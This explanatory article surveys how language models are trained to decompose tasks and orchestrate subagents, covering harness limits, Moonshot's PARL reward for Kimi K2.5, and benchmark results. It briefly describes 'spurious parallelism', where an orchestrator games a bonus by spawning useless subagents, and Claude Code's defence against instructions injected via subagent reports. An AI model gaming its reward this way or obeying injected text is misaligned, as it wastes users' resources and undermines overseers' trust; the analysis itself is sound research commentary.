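# Training models to decompose tasks and orchestrate their own subagents

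## From hand-written agent teams to models that build their own

Learned orchestration means training a language model to manage other language models. Given a large task, the trained model decides whether to split it. If it does, it writes instructions for each part, assigns each to a separate copy of itself or to another model, and combines the results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the best-documented model of this kind, Kimi K2.5, in early 2026. Teams of AI agents were common before then, but programmers chose the members, assigned their jobs and set the order of work.

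A hand-designed team is easier to check before it runs because its plan is written in a file that a person can read. A model that builds its own team makes the plan during the run, based on tendencies it learned in training.

### Agents, harnesses and training

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program runs it in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a tool call, a structured request such as "search the web for this phrase" or "run this file". The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, or when the program stops it.

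The harness, or scaffold, is the program around the model. The model can only output requests, and the harness holds the permissions, runs the tools and enforces limits on time and money. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) lists managing context, using tools efficiently and coordinating subagents as the work of a good harness.

"Context" here means the text the model has in front of it. The context window is the limit on the length of that text, measured in tokens, or pieces of words. Anthropic's Claude models of mid-2025 had windows of about 200,000 tokens, which an agent can exceed by reading a hundred long web pages. One remedy is to give some of the reading to a subagent, an agent with its own fresh window and one narrow job. If the subagent reads thirty pages and returns a paragraph, only the paragraph takes up space in the window of the orchestrator, the agent that created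 the subagent.

To the orchestrator, then, a subagent is another tool that takes in text and returns text. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, but struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

Training sets a model's weights, which determine its policy, the mapping from what the model sees to what it does inside the loop. Copies of the same model share one policy. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, usually a program or another model, gives each rollout a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The developer has to specify how to score the result,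 but not how to do the task well. An orchestrator's rollout also includes everything its subagents did.

### Teams with fixed roles

Suppose a company wants a system that writes small programs on request. A developer working in 2023 might have built it from three agents:

1. A planner receives the customer's request and turns it into a list of steps.
2. A coder receives the list and writes the program.
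3. A critic receives the program and the request, and either lists faults or replies "approved".

If the critic lists faults, the harness sends them to the coder and repeats the last two steps, up to three times. After that, the customer gets the code as it stands.

All three agents may be the same model under different prompts. The model writes the steps, the code and the criticism, but the developer designed the process. The developer decided that there would be three agents, that planning would come before coding, that the critic would see the code but not the planner's reasoning, that there would be at most three rounds, and that the word "approved" would end the run. Because this process is fixed, even a trivial request goes through the planner, and if the critic finds that the plan itself is wrong, it can't send the work back to the planner.

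Several research systems made this design popular in 2023. CAMEL paired an agent that gave instructions as a user with one that followed them as an assistant. ChatDev imitated a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmers and testers who worked through design, coding and testing in turn. MetaGPT wrote a company's operating procedures into the prompts and had its agents exchange documents, such as requirements and designs, rather than chat messages. AutoGen, from researchers at Microsoft and several universities, was a general toolkit for building conversations between agents. It was more flexible than the others because a developer could let a model pick the next speaker, though only from a list the developer had written.

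Fixed-role frameworks are still useful. A bank that must show an auditor the same sequence of checks every time has good reason to fix that sequence in advance. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a documentation page for the company's delegation feature, advises against using the feature where a developer needs "a fixed, deterministic execution graph".

### A lead agent steered by prompts

Anthropic's Research feature, which the company described in June 2025, falls between the 2023 frameworks and the trained orchestrators. A lead agent plans how to investigate a user's question, saves the plan outside its context window, and creates subagents that search in parallel and report back. The lead agent devises the subtasks for each question instead of using ones a developer wrote in advance. It tells each subagent its objective, its output format, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends.

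Anthropic's results persuaded Willison (2025), who had been "pretty skeptical" of multi-agent systems. His commentary, *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes the company's account at length. Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One question was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched sequentially and failed.

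The 90.2% figure comes from a private test on the kind of broad question the system was built for. By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so the team used roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent. Some of the gain comes from this extra work, but the published figures do not show how much.

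The lead agent decided less than the description suggests. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and Anthropic's engineers corrected this mainly by rewriting the prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes the result as a set of roles named by hand, such as a "citations subagent" and a "search subagent", and a prompt that "explicitly hardcodes" how many agents to start.

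"Hardcodes" is a little strong. The prompt that Willison reproduces tells the lead agent to create multiple subagents at the start, "typically" three at once, unless the query is straightforward. A model can depart from that instruction, whereas the coder in the 2023 pipeline could not have added a second coder. But the engineers still judged when three was the right number, and they wrote that judgement in English that anyone could read and edit.

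### Three grades of orchestration

Multi-agent systems can be sorted by where their delegating decisions come from:

- In a **fixed-role framework**, a developer wrote the roles, the order of work and the stopping rule in advance.
- In **prompted orchestration**, a model splits the task and creates the subagents, following written advice on how to do so, and nothing public shows that its developer trained it for the job.
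- In **learned orchestration**, training shaped the splitting and delegating decisions, usually through reinforcement learning on whole team runs.

The code shows whether a system has fixed roles or is prompted to orchestrate, but an outside observer cannot tell whether orchestration is prompted or learned. A model that delegates sensibly may have been trained on thousands of rollouts of delegation, or it may be a strong general model whose training text covered project management. An experiment at Anthropic illustrates the difficulty. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 agents to work on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They supplied 60 statements to prove, 47 lemmas that earlier work had already established, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route. The only structure they imposed was one lead and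 999 helpers, with the lead told to split the work and hand it out. The team finished in 28.7 hours. This shows that the model can organise a very large team with very little advice, but such a success would look the same whether or not Anthropic had rewarded the model for delegating. Placing a system in the learned grade therefore requires a developer's account of the training.

Developers still set limits through the harness in every grade of orchestration, including when the model has learned to orchestrate. When Moonshot tested Kimi K2.5's team mode on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, it capped the orchestrator at 15 steps and each subagent at 100.

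### The forecast that training would replace the prompts

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, predicted that models "natively trained to spawn and coordinate arbitrary instances as needed" would replace hand-written coordination.

Ho and Denain argued mainly by analogy. Users of GPT-4 used to add "let's think step by step" to their questions because it improved the answers, until later training made models reason without the reminder. Ho and Denain thought that prompts naming a "citations subagent" would also become unnecessary once laboratories used enough computing power to let copies of a model practise together. They also argued that the agent facing a task knows more about it than a developer writing months earlier, and can therefore better choose how many subagents to create and of what type. They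 said they would not be surprised by major announcements of such training within a year or two. They acknowledged that customers might balk at the price, and that large gains would come only on tasks whose parts need little shared context. They considered the number of such tasks an open problem, although they believed that most economically valuable tasks are of this kind.

The first major announcement came about five months later, in January 2026, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K2.5 as a model that had learned to direct up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 coordinated steps, "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". The company published the terms of the reward, which the orchestrator earned for results and, early in training, for working in parallel. Roles still appear in Kimi's runs. Moonshot's illustration includes a physics researcher and a fact checker, which the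 orchestrator created for the task.

The evidence is thinner for the other large developers. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed research papers and company material up to 4 May 2026 and called Kimi the clearest public example of trained orchestration. By then, Kimi K2.6 had raised the reported limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, which Zhang treats as company claims that haven't been independently reproduced. The coding agents OpenAI Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which also run work in parallel, had plenty of public documentation, but it covered how they delegate and not whether they were trained to do so with reinforcement learning.

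A few academic groups have also trained orchestrators in the open. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 23 attach the training signal to individual agents and eight to the orchestrator. Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions (when to create a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop) and found no explicit training method for deciding when to stop. The collection is curated, so these counts don't describe the whole field.

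OpenAI's later material mostly adds detail about the product. Its builders' guide to GPT-5.6 explains that a primary agent delegates to subagents and combines their output, and that ChatGPT's "ultra" setting works this way. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent write-up, also reports that ultra creates subagents without being asked, and that they are "trained to cooperate and allowed to communicate with each other during a task". If that phrase is OpenAI's own, it would place ultra at least partly in the learned grade. But the quote is second-hand, and it doesn't specify whether the training covered the decision to split a task or only how existing agents work together, so it is worth following up but isn't enough to classify ultra.

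Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Agents* points the same way but is just as inconclusive. It describes a team that wants Claude to "coordinate with groups of other agents at many different scales", and that will use new harnesses, better infrastructure or finetuning (further training of an existing model) to get there. It lists experience with large-scale reinforcement learning and with multi-agent systems as a plus. This suggests Anthropic is willing to train for better coordination, but the listing doesn't say that it rewards groups of Claudes for working well together.

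The evidence is mixed on the other half of the forecast, that hand-written coordination would fade. Some prompts have become lighter. *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Eric Provencher as saying of the new models that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped", which is close to what Ho and Denain expected. But an example in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, still includes instructions in English to use one subagent for each software release, wait for both, and then combine the results. A setting beside it limits the model to two subagents at once. An unofficial mirror of the Codex code contains a prompt headed *You are the Root Agent*, which instructs the model to "own the plan, the sequencing, and the final outcome". In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*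 (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran describes months of work using harness design to get Claude to build complete applications unaided.

A single agent, rather than a trained team, has sometimes replaced hand-written roles. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises business customers to merge many of their routers, planners and specialist subagents into one agent. In its comparisons across several deployments, a single agent that loaded written instructions as needed frequently did better work than a set of subagents, often faster and at lower cost. One customer had about a dozen specialists behind a single chat window and found that they slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic says companies too often copied their specialists from their own organisation charts. It still recommends subagents for parallel work, verification and tasks that overfill a context window.

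## How an orchestrating model runs a task

Prompted and learned orchestrators run much the same loop. Training changes which requests the model tends to write, but the harness carries them out the same way in either case.

One showcase task in Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* is to find the three leading creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. A run on a task like this goes roughly as follows:

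1. The harness gives the orchestrator the user's request and a list of tools, one of which starts a subagent.
2. The orchestrator works out what the 100 niches are.
3. It writes a batch of spawn calls. A spawn call is a tool call whose main argument is a written assignment, such as "find the three largest channels about home brewing, with subscriber counts".
4. For each call, the harness starts a new agent loop. The new context window holds only the assignment and some standing instructions.
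5. The subagents search at the same time. The pages they read and the dead ends they hit stay in their own windows.
6. Each subagent ends with a short report, which the harness adds to the orchestrator's context.
7. The orchestrator reads the reports. It can merge them, spawn more subagents to fill gaps, or write a final answer, which ends the run.

Moonshot AI reports 100 subagents for this task in one passage and 300 in another. Either way, most of the work happens outside the orchestrator's own loop.

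### What the orchestrator writes in a spawn call

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, define a subagent by four things that the orchestrator chooses when it creates one:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

The AOrchestra orchestrator has no search or coding tools of its own. It can only finish with an answer or delegate to a subagent, which it does by filling in four slots. The instruction (I) states the goal and what counts as success. The context (C) is whatever the subagent needs to know from earlier work. The tools (T) are those the subagent may use, and the model (M) is the one that runs it.

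The paper prints everything one orchestrator wrote while answering a question from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. Gemini 3 Flash played both orchestrator and subagents, with no added training, so this is prompted orchestration. The question was about a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art named after that year's Chinese zodiac animal. How many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in it have a visible hand? The first spawn call, in paraphrase, was:

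| Slot | What the orchestrator wrote |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Identify the exhibition and the set of twelve figures, examine the museum's images (perhaps accession numbers 1975.1.784 to 795), and count the figures with at least one visible hand |
| Context | 2015 was the Year of the Ram, so the exhibition was probably "Celebrating the Year of the Ram" |
| Tools | Nothing (the slot is optional) |
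| Model | "model_1", the only model on offer |

The orchestrator guessed the accession numbers wrong, which led the subagent to unrelated drawings. In the second call it suggested a different set of numbers and warned against the first. Before timing out, the fifth subagent found that the snake's sleeves cover its hands, and the orchestrator copied this into the context of the sixth call. By the seventh call, its tentative answer was 11. It sent three subagents, one after another, to check whether the other animals had visible hands, and then correctly answered 11. The run cost $3.06, compared with an average of $0.79 per question for the same set-up.

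Each subagent in this run started with no knowledge of what the others had done. The sixth knew about the snake only because the orchestrator had written it down. The orchestrator left the tools slot empty in all nine spawn calls and never changed the model, so it steered the subagents only through the instruction and context, both written in plain English. By definition a subagent works from those two alone, but the prompt template for these runs also showed every subagent the original question.

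### Five decisions inside the loop

The first of Zhang's five decisions is when to spawn. AOrchestra's orchestrator has to delegate because it has no other tools. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to consider subagents when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has three or more independent parts. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the setup guide for Codex, Codex creates subagents only when the user explicitly asks. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* that this changed in June 2026, when a new "proactive" mode let Codex decide for itself when to spawn them.

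An orchestrator may choose a ready-made type of agent to delegate to, such as Claude Code's read-only "Explore" agent, or it may choose a model. Ruan and colleagues tested the choice of model by giving an orchestrator several models and their prices. Accuracy on GAIA fell from 80.0% with Gemini 3 Flash throughout to 72.1% with the mixed pool, while the average cost fell only from $0.79 to $0.70. Rewriting the orchestrator's prompt based on past runs raised accuracy to 75.2% and cut the cost to $0.57.

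The orchestrator communicates with its subagents mostly through what it puts in the context slot. Ruan and colleagues tested three options on 50 GAIA questions. The score was 86% when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they received the orchestrator's whole history, and 96% when they received a selection made by the orchestrator. The gap between the best and worst scores is only six questions, so the exact differences mean little, but sending the whole history did no better than sending only the instruction.

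The orchestrator has to make that selection before the work starts. If the instruction turns out to be wrong at step 10, an ordinary subagent keeps following it until it finishes or times out. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how likely help is to arrive in time. Suppose a subagent runs for H steps, a problem is equally likely to arise at any of them, and the orchestrator can step in only at the end. The chance that help arrives within δ steps of the problem is at most δ/H. A 50-step subagent that needs help within five steps therefore has at most a one in ten chance of getting it. The paper's system lets a subagent pause, ask the orchestrator to change its goal, context, tools or budget, and then continue with its memory intact. Across three benchmarks, it raised task success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest alternative.

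The harness helps combine the results. Codex waits until every requested result is in and then writes one response, while Claude Code delivers each background subagent's report as a separate notification. In AOrchestra, another model first reads the subagent's full record and reduces it to a few bullet points. The orchestrator therefore judges the work only from a summary, which can leave out details. Reports can also contain text from web pages, so Claude Code adds a header stating that any instructions inside have no authority from the user.

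Ruan and colleagues describe the end of the museum run as "confident convergence". The orchestrator may have judged the evidence sufficient, but it may also have run out of turns. The harness allowed it ten, the prompt showed how many were left, and it answered on the tenth. Such limits are common. In the systems Zhang surveyed, a run ends when an outside check confirms the answer or when it reaches a fixed number of steps.

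### Why separate contexts help

The space saved grows with the number of subagents. If 100 subagents each read 40,000 tokens of web pages and return 200 tokens, the orchestrator receives 20,000 tokens instead of four million.

Long contexts also cause problems well before they overflow. The concepts page of OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation describes "context pollution", in which logs and exploration notes bury the information that matters, and "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) asked GPT-5 questions that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token dataset. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100, even though its context window holds 272,000 tokens.

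According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the Claude Code documentation as of November 2026, an ordinary subagent starts with its own system prompt, the task message that Claude wrote for it, and usually the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code. It doesn't receive the conversation so far or the files that Claude has already read. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, including the clutter that a fresh context avoids. It still returns only its final result, so its own work doesn't add to the clutter in the main conversation. Forks suit tasks that would take too long to explain.

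### Who controls the next step

In the systems above, the model chooses the actions, but the harness determines whether there is another turn and what the model sees in it. Other designs shift some of that control away from the harness.

A recursive language model, as Zhang, Kraska and Khattab define it, uses code to work through the user's input instead of reading it all directly. The harness stores the input as a variable in a programming session and gives the model only the input's length, a short opening extract and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to inspect the text, split it up and call a model on the pieces. The harness runs the code and gives the model a shortened version of the printed output. The run ends when the code stores an answer in a variable named "Final".

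The main difference from ordinary spawning is that a program makes the calls. An orchestrator that has to write out each assignment can manage dozens or perhaps hundreds, but a three-line loop can call a model on every paragraph of a book, or on every pair of paragraphs.

With GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its calls, the score on the pairs test rose from 0.1 to 58.0. The same system scored 43.9 when it could write code but not make calls. On a test with 1,000 documents to search, it scored 88.0 without calls and 91.3 with them. For another model, Qwen3-Coder, calls lowered the score on questions about code from 66 to 56. Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the text outside the context window and handling it with code, and delegation helps further on some tasks.

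The called models can themselves be recursive language models that make further calls. Allowing three levels of recursion raised GPT-5's pairs score to 76.0 but barely changed its document search score. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, broken output formats, long delays and sharply higher token use.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way, using 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger model. Qwen3-8B's scores rose by a median of 28%. They trained it only to write the code and launch the calls, because they reasoned that answering a call takes little more than general ability.

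A related design builds recursion into text generation. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model writes a reserved marker to open a subproblem and another to return an answer. The system keeps a stack of contexts and shows the model only the top one, so the parent waits while the child works. This saves context but, unlike a swarm, doesn't save time by working in parallel. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same scheme to study how models learn to work from a partial view.

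All these recursive systems still follow a fixed rule for moving from one turn to the next. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removes that rule. The model's output is itself the program that runs the agent:

self-call(prefix) = eval(complete(prefix))

Here "complete" has the model continue a piece of text, and "eval" runs the continuation as a program. That program can use tools, set the model's next input, and end by calling the model again. If it doesn't, the run is over. The harness still executes the program and controls which tools exist, but it no longer keeps a conversation history or starts the next turn.

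O'Connor formalizes the difference by letting h(x, c) be the state that follows when the model writes c in state x. In an ordinary harness, no c can produce certain next states, such as one in which the model has dropped half its history. Under self-programmed execution, the model can reach every state in an equivalent copy of the system by writing the right c.

This freedom required a new programming language, SPELL, because each turn's program contains the previous ones, and running it in the ordinary way would repeat every old action. In SPELL, only the last expression can affect anything outside the program. Models used SPELL fairly well without having been trained on it. On 80 command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 at high effort solved 40 with SPELL and 43 with OpenAI's Codex, which cost about twice as much.

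GPT-5.4 used its freedom to prune its context and batch its tool calls, but it rarely delegated. O'Connor saw only two attempts at delegation, both probably harmful, and telling the model to try it didn't help. Yet in games that required delegation, such as collecting sealed bids from three copies of itself, GPT-5.4 often wrote a working program. The later GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22 of 24 trials with subagents running in the background, compared with nine for GPT-5.4. The ability to delegate was improving quickly, but the models showed little tendency to use it. This gives some reason to think training matters, since giving a model control over orchestration doesn't by itself make it orchestrate.

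In a peer team, one agent can prompt another's next step. Claude Code's agents can have names, and an agent with the messaging tool starts with a list of the other named agents and can message them directly. A message can restart an agent that had finished. The harness does not let an agent use these messages to approve a pending permission request on the user's behalf or to change another agent's permissions.

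### Limits that the harness keeps

Developers still cap how many agents can run and how deeply they can nest, meaning how many layers of subagents can create subagents of their own. The defaults differ a good deal:

| System | Layers of subagents | Running at once | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic, November 2026) | 3 | 20 | No cap on the total over a session |
| Codex (OpenAI, June 2026) | 1 | 6 open agent threads | 30 minutes per worker in batch jobs |
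| AOrchestra (Ruan and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 10 orchestrator turns, 50 steps per subagent |

OpenAI allows only one layer of subagents because a broad instruction to delegate can cause "repeated fan-out", in which each subagent passes the instruction on to more subagents. These caps still apply in Codex's proactive mode. Claude Code enforces its depth limit by not giving ordinary subagents in the bottom layer the tool for spawning more, so they have to do the work themselves. If Claude tries to start a twenty-first subagent, the call fails with an error that includes an instruction not to retry.

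A task can run more subagents than these caps suggest. Users can raise the caps, and Claude Code doesn't apply the limit of 20 in its "ultracode" mode or when Claude resumes a finished subagent. OpenClaw, another agent harness, allows each agent five active children by default, including nested orchestrators. Five children can therefore each have five of their own, for a total of 30 subagents.

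## Training the orchestrator while its subagents stay frozen

A cap on subagents limits how much a model can delegate, but it doesn't teach the model when delegating is worthwhile. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to make that judgement with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). PARL updates only the orchestrator's weights, while the subagents run on frozen, earlier versions of the model.

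Kimi's orchestrator delegates through two tools. The first creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, and the second sends a named subagent a job.

In the Kimi K2.5 report, the model attempts the same task several times, and the learning algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two count as +0.5 and the others as −0.5. The algorithm then makes the text in the better attempts more likely and the text in the worse ones less likely. Under PARL, this applies only to what the orchestrator wrote: its assignments, tool calls and final answer. The algorithm treats the subagents' text as part of the environment, like the contents of a web page, even if a hundred subagents produced most of the words in a run.

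### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

One reason to freeze the subagents is credit assignment. A team can reach the right answer even though several subagents made mistakes, and a failed run can contain plenty of good work. Training every agent on the final score would therefore reinforce the subagents' mistakes in successful runs. When the subagents are frozen, only the orchestrator learns from the score.

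The other reason to freeze the subagents is stability. An orchestrator learns which instructions work by seeing the results its subagents return. If the subagents were learning too, an instruction that worked early in training might fail later because the agent receiving it had changed. Moonshot AI's help page compares PARL to training a football coach while the players keep their existing skills.

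Training on whole teams also takes a lot of computing power. Zhang estimates the resources a rollout uses by adding up the tokens and tool calls of every subagent, plus the orchestrator's own work. The learning rule needs several rollouts of each task. Moonshot saved computing power by starting with small subagents and switching to larger ones later. Its training system can run up to 100,000 agent tasks at once.

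A drawback of freezing the subagents is that training penalizes the orchestrator for their mistakes. If a subagent misreads a page despite a clear instruction, the error counts against the instruction along with the rest of the run. Over many runs some of this noise should average out, but the orchestrator may also learn behaviors that suit the weaknesses of its particular subagents. Kimi's orchestrator trained with intermediate versions of the model as subagents, but in the published tests it directed subagents based on K2.5 itself. Freezing also doesn't make it clear which of the orchestrator's own decisions earned the score, because a good split followed by a bad merge still looks like a failure.

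### A bonus for splitting that fades away

The PARL reward has three parts:

r = λ1·r_parallel + λ2·r_finish + r_perf

The main part, r_perf, measures how well the run solved the task. The other two are bonuses, weighted by λ1 and λ2.

The first bonus, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Moonshot found that without it, training tends to end in "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything as a single agent although it could delegate. This could happen if, early in training, the model solves 40% of tasks alone but only 25% with a team, because it still writes poor assignments. The algorithm then makes working alone more likely, so the model delegates less and never gets the practice that would have raised its success rate with a team above 40%.

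Moonshot hasn't published the formula for r_parallel. Zhang describes it as a reward for real speedup over serial work, but Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", which suggests that it rewards starting subagents whether or not they save time. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) gives an example of such a bonus in a related system. The orchestrator gets half a point if its average number of calls per round reaches a threshold, and a full point for a correct answer. With a threshold of two, a run that made one, four and one calls over three rounds would get the half point, even if three of the four calls in the second round were useless.

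Rewarding the number of subagents encourages what Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism", where the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The second bonus, r_finish, counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete, so an orchestrator gains little from assigning 50 vague subtasks if most never finish. But completion is a weak test of usefulness, because trivial subtasks would also earn the bonus.

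Moonshot therefore reduces λ1 and λ2 to zero over the course of training. Suppose a correct answer earned 1 point and a permanent bonus for using subagents added 0.2. On a question that one search could answer, the orchestrator would score 1 by working alone and 1.2 by creating unnecessary subagents. Once the bonuses are gone, both approaches score 1, so the orchestrator can't raise its reward by creating subagents that don't improve the result.

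The published PARL reward also doesn't favor runs that use less compute. If the model learned to create too many subagents while the bonuses were in place, removing the bonuses would not necessarily undo the habit. Moonshot uses a token budget in some of its reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say whether that budget covers the subagents.

Zhang points out that Moonshot also has not disclosed its schedule for reducing the bonus weights, and Zhang found no principled method in the literature for setting one. Moonshot's training curves show accuracy and the average amount of parallel work rising together, but they don't mark when the weights reached zero. If parallel work kept rising after that point, that would be good evidence that splitting helped on these tasks without a bonus.

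### Counting the longest path

Moonshot limits training runs by "critical steps", a count that ignores work done in the shadow of slower work. It divides a run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The count for the stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t))

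Here t numbers the stages and i numbers the subagents within a stage.

Take a run in which the orchestrator starts three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then writes the answer in one closing step. The first stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 and the second as 1, for a total of 32 critical steps. The agents took 54 steps altogether. The orchestrator could have changed the assignments in several ways:

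| Change to the run | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 54 |
| Split the 30-step job into two jobs of 15 | 17 | 54 |
| Split the 10-step job into two jobs of 5 | 32 | 54 |
| Add ten subagents that do nothing | 32 | 54 |
| Add 97 subagents that each take 30 steps on duplicate work | 32 | 2,964 |

Only splitting the longest job reduces the number of critical steps, so a limit on them trains the orchestrator to find the bottleneck and balance the work. The limit demands more of the orchestrator than a bonus for using many subagents would. However, the metric doesn't count total work. In the last row, 97 redundant subagents increase the total work about 55-fold, but the number of critical steps stays at 32.

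The metric also measures delay only roughly, because it treats all steps as equally long, although a large download can take much longer than a search. It doesn't measure cost, so a run with fewer critical steps could give a user who pays by the token a much larger bill.

### Tasks that are hard to finish alone

Moonshot AI wrote training prompts that favour parallel work without telling the model to work in parallel. Some call for wide search, where the model has to check many independent sources. Moonshot's example is looking up the weather in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Others call for deep search, with several lines of reasoning that come together only at the end. Other prompts involve analysing long documents and downloading many files. A single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within the limits on steps and tool calls, so an orchestrator that happens to divide the work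 scores better, and training reinforces that behaviour.

Moonshot argues that this training teaches the orchestrator whether, when and how to work in parallel. There is little evidence that it learns whether to do so, because Moonshot chose tasks that should usually be split, and its published tests also favour such tasks. It reports no test on tasks where splitting would do harm, such as a proof in which each step depends on the one before, so it is hard to know how well the model recognises when not to split a task.

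The tests also relied on written instructions, in addition to learned habits. According to the description of the tool for assigning jobs in the published test configuration, the model can "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible, to maximize performance". The Kimi team's showcase run contains an even plainer instruction. A user asks for a web page about a complete playthrough of the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, recorded in 32 videos totaling 24 hours and 40 gigabytes. Before creating 32 subagents, the orchestrator notes that a file of standing instructions calls for parallel subagents for any video over 25 megabytes. It later creates nine more to cut short clips and gives at least one of them the exact command to run. Training may well have helped the orchestrator write those assignments, but a person had already decided that the work should be split.

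### Results against a single agent

Moonshot compared Kimi K2.5 working alone and running a swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an in-house benchmark. WideSearch requires an agent to collect large sets of facts. Its score, item-level F1, combines the share of required items the agent found with the share of its items that were correct. The in-house benchmark covers open-web search, batch downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

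| Test | Single agent | Single agent with context resets | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | Not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house benchmark | 41.6 | Not reported | 58.3 |

Crude context management alone accounts for 14.3 of the 17.8 points gained on BrowseComp. In the run that scored 60.6, Moonshot counted a question as failed whenever the agent overflowed its context window. In the run that scored 74.9, the harness deleted the history when it grew too long and let the agent continue. The swarm adds 3.5 points beyond that, on a benchmark that Moonshot ran only once per setting. The WideSearch gain of 6.3 points is an average over four runs, but its baseline had no context management. The in-house gain of 16.7 points comes from tasks that Moonshot designed to reward parallel work.

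The speed results come from WideSearch, where Moonshot measured how long each system took to reach target scores from 30% to 70%. The swarm was 3 times as fast as the single agent at the lowest target and 4.5 times as fast at the highest. The single agent's time roughly quadrupled between those targets, from about 1.8 to over 7 units on Moonshot's scale, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. The technical report calls this execution time, but Kimi's launch post says the savings are in critical steps, which it says translate into a wall-clock saving of up to 4.5 times. If so, Moonshot measured the speedup in the same unit it had limited during training. A large speedup on this kind of task is still believable, since 100 separate facts are easy to look up in parallel.

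Moonshot's help page reports that the swarm raised BrowseComp accuracy from 15.9% to 33.3%, with about 40% fewer critical steps than a single agent with context management. These scores are far below those in Moonshot's technical report, and the page doesn't explain why. An earlier checkpoint or a tighter step limit could account for the difference.

Two comparisons are missing. The first would give the single agent and the swarm the same budget. Moonshot publishes no token counts for these tests, but it warns on its help page that a swarm task uses several times the credit of an ordinary agent task. On BrowseComp, each subagent could take up to 100 steps, so a stage with 20 subagents could take up to 2,000. We can't tell from the results how much of the benefit comes from dividing the work well rather than from doing more of it.

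The second missing comparison matters more for learned orchestration. Moonshot reports no score for the same model with the same delegation tools but without PARL. The table therefore shows how much a swarm adds to a single agent, but not how much of that gain comes from training the orchestrator, and a good prompt might have achieved much of it.

Moonshot released the weights of the finished model, so outside researchers could fill part of the gap by running the swarm and counting its tokens. But Zhang judges that Moonshot has disclosed too little about the optimisation, data and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) for anyone to reproduce the training. The technical report names the optimiser and gives the learning rule, but it leaves out the values of λ1 and λ2, the limit on critical steps and the prompts themselves.

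### Later Kimi models

The swarm's advantage on BrowseComp stayed small in the next model, at 3.1 points. Moonshot AI's April 2026 launch post, *Kimi K2.6*, reports 83.2 for a single agent with context resets and 86.3 for the swarm. On WideSearch, a single K2.6 agent with some context management scored 80.8, slightly more than the K2.5 swarm. The post does not explain how Moonshot trained the K2.6 swarm or what changed since K2.5.

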